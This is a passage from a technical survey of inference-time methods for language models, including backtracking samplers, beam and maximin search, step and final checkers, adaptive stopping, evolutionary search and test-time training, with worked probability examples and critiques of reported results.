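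Botta and colleagues prove a related result for a case where the rule is known and the model is not. The model writes D − 1 random bits and then adds a last bit that makes the number of ones odd. After one secret prefix, it makes the number even instead. The task is to produce a string with an even number of ones that the model could have written. Only a query with exactly the secret prefix reveals it, so a procedure must search among 2^(D−1) possibilities. Botta and colleagues state the bound as 2^(D−1) calls to the model. A search in random order takes about half that many on average, which is still exponential in D.

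A prefix checker that uses only the rule about even strings would not help here, because every unfinished string can still be completed to an even one. The checker also needs information about which completions this model can produce.

The count of 2D draws leaves out the work of meeting that requirement. The knapsack problem, for example, is to choose weights from a list so that they add up to a given total. Checking a finished selection is easy, but finding one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. A perfect prefix checker would make the search easy, because one could go through the weights one at a time and include each one if the checker confirmed that a solution was still possible. But to confirm this, the checker would have to solve the knapsack problem itself. The exponential saving is real when someone supplies the checker, but if a developer has to build it, some or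 all of the difficulty may move into the checker. In practice, the developer settles for a learned approximation.

### An acceptable output or a representative one

Checking whether a prefix can still succeed is enough to produce one acceptable output, but it distorts how often each acceptable output appears. Suppose a string of three fair bits is acceptable if it contains at least one zero. Seven of the eight strings qualify, so each should appear 14.3% of the time. A step checker accepts every first and second bit, since a zero can still follow. It forces the last bit to be zero only after "11". The string "110" therefore appears 25% of the time and the other six 12.5% each.

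Token reweighting corrects this by weighting each bit by the share of its completions that succeed, but only if the shares are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors in learned estimates of these shares can grow.

### Two failures that grow with length

In their first example, a model writes the symbols *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and an output is acceptable if it contains no *c*. After any prefix without a *c*, the symbols *a* and *b* are equally good. The scorer is exact, except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by a small factor, say 10%. At each step, the system chooses *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

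| Length | Average number of a's, exact scores | Average number of a's, 10% overrating | Probability in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 6% |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 98% |

The last column shows the share of probability that would have to move to restore the correct distribution. This share grows in proportion to the error times the square root of the length until it approaches 100%. The excess of a's grows in proportion to the length, while the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length, so the excess eventually becomes larger than the variation.

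Every output in this example is still acceptable because the scorer gives no credit to a prefix containing a c. The errors change only how often each output appears. In the second example, the errors also lower the score.

Each step is now a 0 or a 1, the model chooses between them at random, and the final score is the share of ones. Under the target distribution that Rohatgi and colleagues choose, each step is a 1 with probability 73%. The scorer gives each prefix the exact value of the prefix one step shorter, and its scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two. But a 0 and a 1 always get the same score, because the score doesn't depend on the newest step. The system therefore produces ones only half the time, as the unguided model does. The KL divergence between the distribution it produces and the target is 0.12 nats per step, or 12 nats after a hundred steps.

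Something similar can happen in mathematics if a scorer recognises a bad substitution only once the next line has become unmanageable.

In both examples, the scores are inconsistent with one another. They do not equal the average of the scores one step later, weighted by the model's probabilities, as exact scores would. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not build up when the scores are consistent in this way, even if they are exact only for a slightly different target. Scores defined as a ratio between a trained model's probabilities and the original model's are automatically consistent. This may explain why, in earlier work they cite, such scores guided generation better than separately trained value functions.

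A scorer can have a small average error and still fail to guide a long output. Suppose again that only one unknown 20-bit string is acceptable. A scorer that returns zero for the first ten bits and exact values after that is never wrong by more than 0.001, because the chance of success is tiny during the first half. But it gives no guidance until the model has guessed more than half of the string. The ratio between the estimated and true values matters more for guidance than the difference between them.

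### Going back: the VGB algorithm

The lagging scorer shows whether a step was good only after the next step is written, so a system that only moves forward cannot use it. When the checker rejects a prefix, Botta and colleagues' system erases the last few tokens and rewrites them with the model's most likely choices, up to a fixed number of times. They report that, with a trained checker, this improves efficiency, accuracy and diversity when CodeLlama writes test cases for Python functions. But a developer has to choose how many tokens to erase and how often.

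VGB, or value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking, derives the chance of going back from the scores. Rohatgi and colleagues adapted it from a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for sampling and counting problems. It works as follows:

1. If an exact score for complete outputs is available, the system uses it for them. It uses the learned scorer for all prefixes.
2. It starts with an empty output.
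3. In each round, it stays where it is with probability one half. This pause is there for the mathematical analysis.
4. Otherwise, it gives a weight to every possible move. Erasing the last step has a weight equal to the score of the current prefix. Adding a step has a weight equal to the model's probability for that step times the score of the longer prefix.
5. It picks a move at random in proportion to these weights.
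6. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the current output if it is complete, and otherwise starts again.

Suppose the current prefix scores 0.2, and the model is equally likely to continue with A, which scores 0.4, or B, which scores 0. The system weights going back by the current prefix's score, 0.2, and each continuation by its probability times its score, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for A and 0 for B. It therefore goes back half the time, as it always does in the middle of an output when the scores are exact. If the scorer had wrongly given the current prefix 0.6, the system would go back 75% of the time. The system moves to an overrated prefix too often, but it also goes back from it more often.

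With the lagging scorer, the system goes back 65% of the time after adding a 0 and 41% of the time after adding a 1, so it can still remove a bad step even though the score comes late.

Errors in the scores of unfinished prefixes cancel exactly over many rounds, so they change how long the process takes but not which distribution of complete outputs it approaches. In the long run, the system crosses each link between a prefix and a one-step extension equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the model's probability for the longer prefix times that prefix's score. A complete output has only one link, the one leading back, so the time the system spends there is proportional to p(y) times the final score, which is the target distribution.

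### What VGB guarantees and what it costs

Let H be the number of steps, and suppose every prefix score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB comes as close as desired to the target distribution after a number of rounds on the order of

H² × (1 + ε)⁴

leaving out logarithmic factors. At that point, its output is complete with a probability of at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so the system may have to repeat the whole process on the order of H times. The total grows as H³, though a known modification reduces this to H². For an output of 100 tokens, that means somewhere between ten thousand and a million moves before constants, compared with 100 for a system that only moves forward. The moves also have to happen one after another. This is a heavy price next to ordinary generation and a small one next to whole-output filtering, whose cost can double with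 every added token.

The exact cancellation depends on an exact final score, such as a set of tests that fully captures what the user wants. If the final score is also learned, no procedure can be sure of reaching the target distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues then prove a weaker guarantee, which requires the ratios between estimated and true values to be close to 1 only on average over the target's outputs. For all but a share δ of those outputs, VGB's probability is lower than the target's by a factor of at most

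48 × H × (1 + ε)² / δ

With H = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the factor is 192,000. It grows only in proportion to the length, and applying best-of-N to several VGB outputs can compensate for it if an exact score is available to make the final choice. However, the factor gives little practical assurance for a long output.

Ordinary training does not guarantee even the weaker condition, because it reduces errors on outputs the model usually writes, while the condition concerns outputs common under the target. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases where a scorer is nearly perfect on average over the model's outputs but contains no information about the rare branch that leads to most of the target distribution. A small mean squared error is not enough either, even under both distributions.

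### Experiments with VGB

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues used a simpler version that stops at the first complete output, which saves time but can bias the result. Two of the tasks were artificial and small enough that the relevant measures were easy to compute. For the language model tasks, the researchers used less direct measures.

VGB came closer to the target distribution than the forward-only sampler on the task with the symbols a, b and c, with trained scorers and outputs of 5 to 10 symbols. Its advantage grew with output length. The number of moves it needed grew roughly with the square of the length when the scorer had plenty of training data, and possibly much faster when it had little.

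A second task showed the same delay. The model writes groups of four or five bits, and the last bit of each group is determined by the others. An output is acceptable if all these last bits are zero. A trained scorer easily recognises a bad group once it is complete, but it has trouble one bit earlier, when the choice is still open. If the scorer had no information at that point, a forward-only system would get ten groups right about once in a thousand attempts. VGB found an acceptable output faster, even in wall-clock time, and its advantage grew with length. The advantage disappeared when the scorer had barely been trained.

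Rohatgi and colleagues also trained a small language model to write balanced brackets, mostly square ones, then had it complete strings that began with round brackets. They compared VGB with block-by-block selection and with a version that samples blocks in proportion to their scores, using up to 32 candidates per block. After the first few rounds of scorer training, no setting of either method beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers.

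The results with ordinary language models are more modest. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than the forward-only sampler, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. The two methods were about equal in the types of object they tested and in the share of distinct test cases. Another task was to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". The only scorer combined a check for that letter with a rough guess of how often the model would use it at each later token. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those of a system that simply blocks forbidden tokens.

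None of these tasks is a long reasoning problem, and the benefits mostly required extra computation. The results support the claim that backtracking corrects scoring errors, but they do not show that it is worth the extra computation in a working system.

### How a hopeless prefix gets the highest score

VGB samples from a distribution, whereas beam search and block selection keep the highest-scoring prefixes. They are therefore subject to the same effect as best-of-N with an imperfect scorer, but at every step. Joo and Klabjan analyse this effect by dividing prefixes into viable ones, which can still lead to the right answer, and hopeless ones, which cannot. They model each score as the true value plus a bias and an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

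Their argument uses an arbitrary cutoff. Greedy selection fails whenever every viable prefix scores below the cutoff and at least one hopeless prefix scores above it. Let Γ be the largest advantage that any viable candidate has over any hopeless one before the random error. For every number λ, the probability of failure is then at least

Φ(λ/σ)^V × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^U]

where V and U are the numbers of viable and hopeless candidates, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. More hopeless candidates give the random errors more chances to produce an extreme score, and fewer viable ones leave less competition for it.

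For example, suppose a single viable prefix is better than each hopeless one by two standard deviations of the scoring error. The chance that at least one hopeless prefix outscores it is 8% when there is only one, 41% when there are 15, and 62% when there are 63.

In practice, more candidates also bring more viable ones. Suppose each candidate has a 10% chance of being viable and the advantage is again two standard deviations. Greedy selection then fails at a step with these probabilities:

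| Candidates | No viable candidate | Viable candidates outranked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 5% | 71% |
| 16 | 19% | 20% | 39% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 13% | 13% |

Drawing more candidates therefore helps overall here, although scoring errors cancel much of the gain between 4 and 16 candidates. If the errors were heavy-tailed, good candidates would be outranked more often as the number of candidates grew. The theorem gives only a lower bound on failure, so it does not establish that a wider search is worse.

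The risk of failing somewhere in a solution certainly grows with the number of steps. If greedy selection has a 13% chance of failing at each step, it gets through ten steps without failing only about 25% of the time. According to the abstract, hopeless prefixes become more likely to receive misleadingly high scores as reasoning gets deeper. The theorems instead show that the chances of failure at each step combine. Joo and Klabjan even assume that scoring errors do not grow from one step to the next, since later prefixes are closer to the answer.

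The analysis also treats a failure as final, which follows from the definition of a hopeless prefix. But a model that detects its own mistakes can recover from most wrong steps, so few of its prefixes are hopeless, and a bad choice usually lowers its chance of success without reducing it to zero.

With a wider beam, errors are less likely to remove every viable prefix, but the search can still fail when exact average scores favour the worse opening, as in the earlier example with openings A and B. In a construction by Rohatgi and colleagues with strings of 20 bits, every beam up to 512 prefixes wide drops the opening that leads to the best outputs and ends with a score of about 0.002. In the same construction, sampling in proportion to probability times score has an expected final score of at least one third.

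### Maximin search

Joo and Klabjan's remedy is the similarity penalty described in the discussion of beam search. They call the resulting method maximin search because it looks for the set of prefixes with the highest total value in the worst case.

They also give a condition under which the penalty rescues a beam that contains only hopeless prefixes. Let w be the beam width and B the strength of the penalty. Suppose the weakest prefix in the beam has a similarity of at least α to each of the others, while the best viable prefix outside has a similarity of at most β to them. Replacing the weakest prefix with the viable one then improves the penalised total if the gap between their scores is less than

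B × (w − 1)/w × (α − β)

With a width of 4, B = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the viable prefix can score up to 0.12 lower. The condition does not protect the viable prefix if the hopeless prefixes are all different or if the viable one scores much lower.

The system measures similarity by comparing the reward model's internal representations of the prefixes. Finding the best set exactly is hard, so the system builds approximate sets and improves them by swapping one prefix at a time. This added about 0.3% to the running time with 16 candidates. The penalty should reflect the size of the scorer's errors, but that is unknown during use, so the system instead uses how much the step scores vary within a solution. This is a heuristic, so the worst-case guarantee does not strictly apply to the working system.

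Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small models, both guided by a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH-500 was:

| Model and number of candidates | Best-of-N | Step-guided beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
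| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Ordinary step-guided search had no clear advantage over best-of-N, even though it used the same reward model at every step. Maximin search beat both in all four rows. On GSM8K, its lead over best-of-N was 0.5 to 1.6 points.

The paper claims an average improvement of 17–35% over step-guided search, which is hard to reconcile with its own results. Averaging the relative gains over the four benchmarks gives between 3% and 28%, depending on the model and the number of candidates. Much of this gain comes from two AIME competitions with 30 problems each. For example, with Phi-3.5-mini and 16 candidates, accuracy on AIME 2024 doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, a difference of little more than one problem. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the average gain was about 1.9 percentage points. The paper also counts 14 of 16 comparisons as wins, but four of them are ties.

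Joo and Klabjan tested the theory more directly by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 1 to the step scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. Accuracy fell by 12.7% for ordinary step-guided search and by 1.4% for maximin search, relative to each method's result without added noise. With a standard deviation of 3, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%. On so few problems, a drop of 1.4% is about one problem, but maximin search lost less accuracy at both noise levels, as the theory predicts.

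### The ten-step example with imperfect checkers

Suppose now that the step checker in the ten-step example, where each step is right with probability 0.8, accepts every correct step but also passes a share f of wrong ones, independently each time. The model rewrites a step until the checker accepts it. The probability that an accepted step is right is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × f)

For f = 20%, this is 95.2%, and all ten steps are right 61% of the time. The model writes about 12 steps on average.

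A final checker that accepts every correct solution gives a higher share of correct outputs than step-by-step feedback only if it accepts less than about 7.6% of wrong solutions. At that rate, the two methods produce correct outputs equally often, but the final checker needs 5.7 complete solutions on average, or 57 steps.

The 7.6% figure is the share of wrong solutions that a final checker would accept if it applied the step checker to each step of a finished solution and accepted the solution only when every step passed. Many wrong solutions contain several wrong steps, so the checker has several chances to catch one. Checking during generation and checking at the end are therefore equally accurate when they use the same judgments, and differ only in how much text the model writes. To be more accurate, a final checker needs information that the step checker lacks, such as the result of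 running a finished program.

How the two compare with each other depends on length. The middle columns of this table assume a step checker that passes 20% of wrong steps and a final checker that passes 5% of wrong solutions, whatever their length:

| Steps | Correct outputs, step checker | Correct outputs, final checker | Final checker is better if it passes fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 20% |
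| 5 | 78% | 91% | 13% |
| 10 | 61% | 71% | 7.6% |
| 13 | 53% | 54% | 5.2% |
| 14 | 51% | 48% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 38% | 19% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 9% | 0.03% | 0.015% |

The final checker does better on solutions of up to 13 steps, and the step checker does better from 14 steps on. On short solutions, the step checker's errors have few chances to accumulate, but the final checker is more accurate. On long solutions, correct answers are so rare that the final checker accepts more wrong solutions than correct ones, even if it accepts only a small share of the wrong ones. A final checker might catch a larger share of wrong solutions as they get longer, because they contain more errors. The step checker would then overtake it later or not at all.

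Neither checker is good enough for fifty steps. Keeping 61% of outputs correct at that length would require a step checker that passes at most 3.9% of wrong steps, about a fifth of the rate allowed at ten steps, or a final checker that passes only about nine in a million wrong solutions.

Rejecting correct steps also lowers accuracy when the checker passes some wrong ones, because each rejection gives the model another chance to write a wrong step that passes. If the step checker rejected half of all correct steps and still passed 20% of wrong ones, the share of correct ten-step outputs would fall from 61% to 39%.

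The two checkers can also work together. If the step checker guides the model through ten steps and the final checker then accepts or rejects the result, 97% of accepted outputs are correct, provided the final checker still catches 95% of the wrong solutions that got past the step checker. The model writes about 19 steps on average. With the final checker alone, it writes 66 steps on average, and 71% of accepted outputs are correct.

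## Feedback between complete attempts

A checker that reads only complete solutions can still affect what the model writes if its result arrives before the next attempt begins. The simplest use of the result is to decide whether to try again. A system can also add the result to the next prompt, use it to choose which earlier solution to build on, or train the model on it.

### Deciding whether to draw again

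Adaptive stopping draws samples one at a time or in small batches and ends when another sample is no longer worth its cost. Let u be the percentile of the best sample so far among the model's outputs for the request, written as a number between 0 and 1. One more sample improves on it by (1 − u)²/2 on average. If a sample costs c on the same scale, the system should stop once u exceeds

1 − √(2c)

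This is rejection sampling with a threshold set by cost, and it again needs about half as many samples as best-of-N. With c = 0.001, the threshold is at the 95.5th percentile, and the system draws about 22 samples on average instead of 44.

A saving of this size is close to the maximum, which Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, give as 1/2 − 1/(2N) at equal average percentile, or 48.75% for N = 40. Reaching it requires drawing samples one at a time and knowing the percentile of each, but a real system has only their scores. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) estimates the upper tail of the score distribution from the samples drawn so far. *BEACON* (2025) keeps a running estimate of the mean and spread of the scores, and draws more samples when that estimate is uncertain.

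To limit waiting, Jacobson and colleagues allow only two batches. The best score in the first determines whether they draw a second and how large it is. If the best score is at the 90th percentile, 20 more samples raise it by 5.8 percentile points on average. If it is at the 99th, they raise it by less than 0.1.

Averaged over 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, this rule matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer samples. The saving would have been 25% if the percentiles had been known exactly. It disappeared when waiting time counted heavily and every batch took the same time regardless of size. These figures come from simulations with stored scores and artificial delays.

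Stopping rules leave the sampling distribution unchanged, so no output can become more likely by a factor larger than the average number of draws.

A stopping rule can also let the system decline to answer, but this requires a score with a meaningful zero. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, get such a score by letting annotators reject both answers in a comparison. A positive score means a person is more likely to accept the answer than reject it. Their system draws a small batch of answers, compares the best score so far with a threshold, and draws another batch if the score is too low.

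With the threshold at zero, the system returned answers about 22% faster than best-of-32. The safer setting raises the threshold as the number of samples grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a bad answer with a misleadingly high score. If 90% of single samples on hard requests score below zero, the threshold for 32 samples is set so that 90% of batches of 32 would have no sample above it. About one sample in 300 scores above that threshold.

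On 1,000 prompts, best-of-32 wrongly accepted 210 answers, compared with 104 for a single sample. Two batches of 16 with the higher thresholds wrongly accepted 63. Most of the improvement probably comes from the higher thresholds, which would also work for ordinary best-of-32. The test was also small. It used a model with 270 million parameters to continue film reviews, and a sentiment classifier in place of the annotators.

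### Scores that give a direction

Feedback can improve the next attempt only if it contains some information about what to change. Suppose a good program needs five changes in a fixed order, and the model has a 1 in 20 chance of making each one in any attempt. Independent sampling produces all five about once in 3.2 million attempts. If every change raises the score, a system that always builds on its best program needs about 20 attempts per change, or 100 in total. If the score stays at zero until all five changes are present, the system cannot tell that a program with four of them is better than one with none, so it again needs about 3.2 million attempts.

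A bare pass/fail verdict is a score of the second kind. Until a program passes, the verdict only rules out the programs already tried. A written message can be more useful than either kind of score. If it includes the input on which the program failed and the line that caused the failure, the chance of making the right change may rise well above one in 20.

### Revision in the prompt

The simplest way to use such a message is to add it to the prompt. The model writes a solution, a program runs the tests, and the next prompt contains the original request, the test result, and sometimes the failed solution. The cycle repeats until a solution passes or the budget runs out.

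Successive revisions tend to resemble one another. Suppose a model picks one of two approaches at random. The first solves the problem with probability 0.2 per attempt, and the second never does. At least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 65% of the time. If a chain of ten attempts keeps its first approach, the chance of success falls to 45%, or to 50% if feedback doubles the success rate of the good approach to 0.4. With the same feedback, two separate chains of five attempts succeed 71% of the time. Splitting the attempts combines the benefits of feedback and fresh starts, and Snell and colleagues (2024) found that the best split depends on the difficulty of the problem.

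*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) compared revision with independent sampling on difficult programming questions, using Qwen3-8B and up to 2,750 attempts per question. On nine very hard questions, where 64 independent samples contain a solution less than 3% of the time, revision succeeded in 35.6% of cases and independent sampling in 41.5%. On 19 hard questions, revision succeeded in 68.4% of cases and independent sampling in 72.3%.

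One reason may be the limited length of the prompt. On the very hard questions, the feedback reached the 32,000-token limit after about 1,000 attempts, and the system then discarded the oldest messages. Another possible reason is that the model imitates its failed programs. Revision worked significantly better when the prompt contained only the error messages and not the programs themselves. In a related test, when the model could see its first attempt, its second produced the same test output 30% of the time, compared with 10% when it could not. A larger model might revise better, since the benefit of error messages in the researchers' training experiments grew with model size.

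### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps many earlier solutions instead of a single chain. Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduced an influential version, FunSearch, for mathematical problems, and Novikov and colleagues followed in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which applies the idea to longer programs. The basic cycle is:

1. The system stores one or more initial programs with their scores.
2. It picks some stored programs, favouring high scores but sometimes taking a low one.
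3. It puts them in a prompt and asks the model for an improved version.
4. It runs and scores the new program and adds it to the store.
5. When the budget runs out, it returns the program with the highest score.

Low-scoring programs stay in the store because the best program so far may not lead to better ones. For the same reason, some systems keep several separate populations. *CreativeBench* (2026) gives typical settings for OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve: 10,000 rounds, up to 1,000 stored programs and five populations, which exchange a tenth of their programs every 50 generations. A filter removes near-duplicates.

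Researchers usually compare new systems of this kind with older ones. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), in which the model also designs and runs experiments, reached OpenEvolve's final quality at lower cost in five of six tests, often for less than 20 cents. Neither result shows whether evolution beats independent sampling.

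*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared independent sampling, an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve, and a simple sequential method on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. In the sequential method, the model writes a batch of programs, then is shown a random selection of those that ran without error and writes another batch. The method uses the programs' scores only to make the final choice.

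Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine mathematical problems, and the sequential method on six. On ten optimisation tasks, with 50 programs per task, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. The mathematical comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of the closer results may be due to chance. But it gives little reason to think that elaborate selection helps at this budget.

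How the problem was formulated and what the prompt contained affected results more than the choice of method. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated one of the nine problems, all three methods improved its bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, whereas the methods had been indistinguishable on the original version. ShinkaEvolve found its best published result for packing circles into a square in three of three runs when the prompt included expert advice, and in one of three with a minimal prompt. If a published comparison gives each system its own prompt, the differences it reports may therefore come from the prompts.

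### Training on the problem at hand

Evolutionary search leaves the model's weights unchanged, while test-time training updates them between attempts, so what the model learns does not have to fit in a prompt. Niu and colleagues treat test-time training as a separate way to improve answers because it changes the model's state as well as using more computation.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a method that combines training with a store of earlier solutions. In each of 50 rounds, it picks eight starting points from the store and has the model write 64 attempts from each. It scores all 512 attempts, adds them to the store and updates the model's weights. A run uses 25,600 attempts and costs about $500 with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

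Because the method seeks one exceptional solution, it departs from ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways. First, when it chooses a starting point, it judges each candidate by the best solution that came from it, whereas tree search normally uses the average. Second, when it updates the model, it gives an attempt with score R a weight proportional to exp(β × R), divides by the average weight and subtracts one. Suppose four attempts score 0, 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary training, which subtracts the average score, gives them −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2, the new rule gives −0.99, −0.94, −0.53 and 2.46, so it reinforces only the best attempt. In practice, the method adjusts β during the run and adds a KL penalty.

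Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the method with best-of-25,600 and OpenEvolve, using the same model and number of attempts. The mathematical tasks involve bounds, and the denoising tasks involve measurements of gene activity in single cells.

| Task | Better | Best-of-25,600 | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
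| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Denoising, first test set | Higher | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Denoising, second test set | Higher | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

TTT-Discover did best on every problem, and its first two bounds improved on all published ones. OpenEvolve beat independent sampling on all but the Erdős problem, even though its long prompts caused many replies to be cut off. On the Erdős problem, independent sampling alone improved on AlphaEvolve's bound of 0.380924.

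Another experiment separates the effect of training from the effect of reusing earlier solutions. The task was to speed up a GPU program, and the fastest human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Reuses earlier solutions | Updates the weights | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No (best-of-25,600) | 5,352 |
| No | Yes | 5,274 |
| Yes | No | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

Training by itself had almost no effect, but combined with reuse it cut the running time by another 42%. This fits the example of the five changes. Because running time is a graded score, a store of solutions can accumulate small improvements over many rounds. However, the result comes from a single task, apparently with one run per setting.

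TTT-Discover needs graded scores. If attempts are only marked pass or fail, standard reinforcement learning can't learn from them until one succeeds. Hübotter and colleagues avoid this problem by training on error messages. After a failed attempt, the model computes the probability of each token in that attempt twice, once from the original request and once with the error message added. If a token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the message is added, the token was probably part of the mistake, and training moves its probability without the message towards 0.1. This method requires no successful attempt and no second model.

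Within 2,750 attempts, the method solved the very hard questions in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling, and the hard ones in 78%, compared with 72.3%. It took 321 attempts to solve one question that neither independent sampling nor revision solved. The abstract's figure of three times fewer attempts for the same success applies at a success rate of 22% on the very hard questions. The comparison counts attempts but not training. The size of the advantage is uncertain, since there were only nine questions, chosen because at least one of the methods could solve them.

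### Waiting, and a scorer under repeated attack

All of these methods are less parallel than best-of-N. TTT-Discover, for example, must finish each of its 50 rounds before starting the next. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests on math problems, the two simple methods took one to three hours per problem, and ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

Feedback also makes errors in the scorer easier to exploit. Suppose the five changes in the earlier example lead to a bad program that the scorer rates highly. Independent sampling would still need about 3.2 million attempts to find it, and a system that builds on its highest-scoring programs would need about 100. With feedback, over-optimisation can therefore begin at a number of attempts that would be safe with best-of-N.

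*The Little Scientist* (2026) found that in three open evolutionary systems, programs from the last phase of each run had nearly perfect scores on the measure that guided the search but did poorly on separate data. Some produced no usable results on that data. Programs from the middle of the runs did not have this problem.

Adaptation does not explain all of the decline on new data. Gideoni and colleagues used three systems to design procedures for answering competition questions through several model calls. Accuracy fell by more than 10% between the questions used for selection and a newer set, while simple majority voting lost about 5%. The decline also affected independent sampling. When the researchers measured the chosen procedures ten times instead of three, accuracy fell even on the original questions, so the systems had partly selected procedures that scored well by chance. Measuring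 the top fifth of candidates again before choosing reduces this error with about half the resources needed to measure every candidate more carefully. It does not help against a program that gets an undeserved high score every time. Avoiding that error requires making the final choice with a scorer that was not used in the search.

### Self-correction within one output

When a reasoning model corrects itself within a single long output, its written assessments of its own work serve as intermediate feedback because they affect the text that follows. A system can still sample several such outputs and filter them with an external scorer.

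The model's judgment requires no extra scorer calls, but it adds no outside information. A misunderstanding that caused a mistake may also cause the model to approve it. Checking can also become unproductive. Hübotter and colleagues give an example from a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, whose 5,549-token answer to a chemistry question contains the word "Wait" 25 times, repeats one calculation four times and ends with the wrong answer. The same base model, trained with their method, answered correctly in 764 tokens. Across their science and tool-use tasks, their models' answers were on average less than a third as long and more accurate overall. These results show that much of the extra text was unnecessary, but they don't prove that brevity helped, because the two kinds of training differ in other ways.

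### Longer reasoning or more samples

The same number of tokens can produce one long output or several shorter ones. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time with 4,000 tokens and 55% of the time with 16,000. Four short samples with an exact checker succeed 87% of the time. If the checker accepts every correct answer but also 30% of wrong ones, returning the first accepted answer succeeds 67% of the time. If it accepts 60% of wrong ones, success falls to 52%, below the single long output. Longer reasoning therefore has the clearest advantage when no good checker is available.

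Experiments from 2025 disagree on whether extended or sequential reasoning works better than independent samples. In *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, Ghosal and colleagues made reasoning models think for longer. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, and spending the same budget on several independent outputs with a majority vote did better. Zeng and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, found that correct solutions were often shorter than wrong ones to the same question, and that parallel samples gave better coverage than longer reasoning. But in *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra had models build on their previous attempts, which beat independent samples with voting at equal token budgets in nearly all the configurations they tried.

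Different methods of lengthening may explain part of the disagreement. Forcing a model to continue after it has finished can make it abandon a correct answer, whereas a new attempt based on an old one can start with a better plan. Voting is a weak way to use independent samples when an exact checker is available, so results based on votes may understate what more samples could achieve on programming tasks or formal proofs.

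Even with an exact checker, a few long outputs can sometimes be a better use of a token budget than many short ones. For the problem above, 64,000 tokens are enough for sixteen short outputs, which almost always include a correct one, or four long outputs, which include one 96% of the time. But if a harder problem has a success probability of 0.1% with 4,000 tokens and 10% with 16,000, the sixteen short outputs include a correct one 1.6% of the time and the four long ones 34%.

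## Experiments that compare the two directly

An experiment testing whether guiding a model during generation works better than filtering its finished outputs should give both methods the same base model, scoring function and resources. Resources can mean the tokens the model generates, the computation used for scoring or the time the user waits. Methods that match on one of these measures can still differ widely on another.

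### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters writes solutions of ten 50-token steps, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scores them, and each token takes one unit of computation per billion parameters. Best-of-16 generates 8,000 tokens and scores 8,000, which takes 8,000 + 7 × 8,000 = 64,000 units. Beam search with 16 candidates also generates 8,000 tokens, but if the reward model reprocesses every prefix from the start after each step, it processes 44,000 tokens, and the total rises to 316,000 units, about five times as much. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes the solutions instead, beam search takes only 1.4 times as much computation as best-of-16. Comparing the methods by generated tokens alone therefore understates the extra computation of guided search most when the reward model is large relative to the model writing the solutions.

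Four studies from 2024 and 2025 compare the methods using the same base model and scorer, but they account for computation differently. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) and *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) give each method the same number of sampled answers and don't count the computation used for scoring. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plots accuracy against the amount of generation and, separately, against running time. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports how many tokens each method generated but doesn't keep that number the same across methods.

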